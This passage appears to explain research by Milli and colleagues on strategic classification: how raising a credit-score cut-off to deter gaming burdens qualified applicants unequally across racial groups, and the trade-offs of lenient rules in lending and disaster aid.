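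The burden can also fall unequally. If two groups have the same scores but one needs twice as much effort to gain each point, the gap between their burdens equals the burden of the other group, so it nearly quadruples when the cut-off rises from 60 to 70. A gap also arises if people who repay tend to have lower scores in one group than in the other. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. In their calculations, every increase in the cut-off widened the gap. They assumed how much effort it takes to raise a score, so the data support the direction of this effect but not its size.

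But a lenient rule can also harm people. At a cut-off of 50, the lender gives loans to 20 people who default, and Milli and colleagues note that such a loan can harm the borrower in the long run. They also discuss aid after a natural disaster. People in real need may find it very hard to change their features, which is a reason to avoid a strict rule. But if aid goes to people who game a lenient rule, less is left for those in need. The paper recommends a cut-off between the two extremes in such cases. It also suggests raising the cut-off gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new rule, and a strict rule would burden qualified applicants before much gaming had begun.

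The theorem does not account for real improvement. Milli and colleagues accept that the burden on already qualified people may be justified if those who raise their scores also become more likely to repay.
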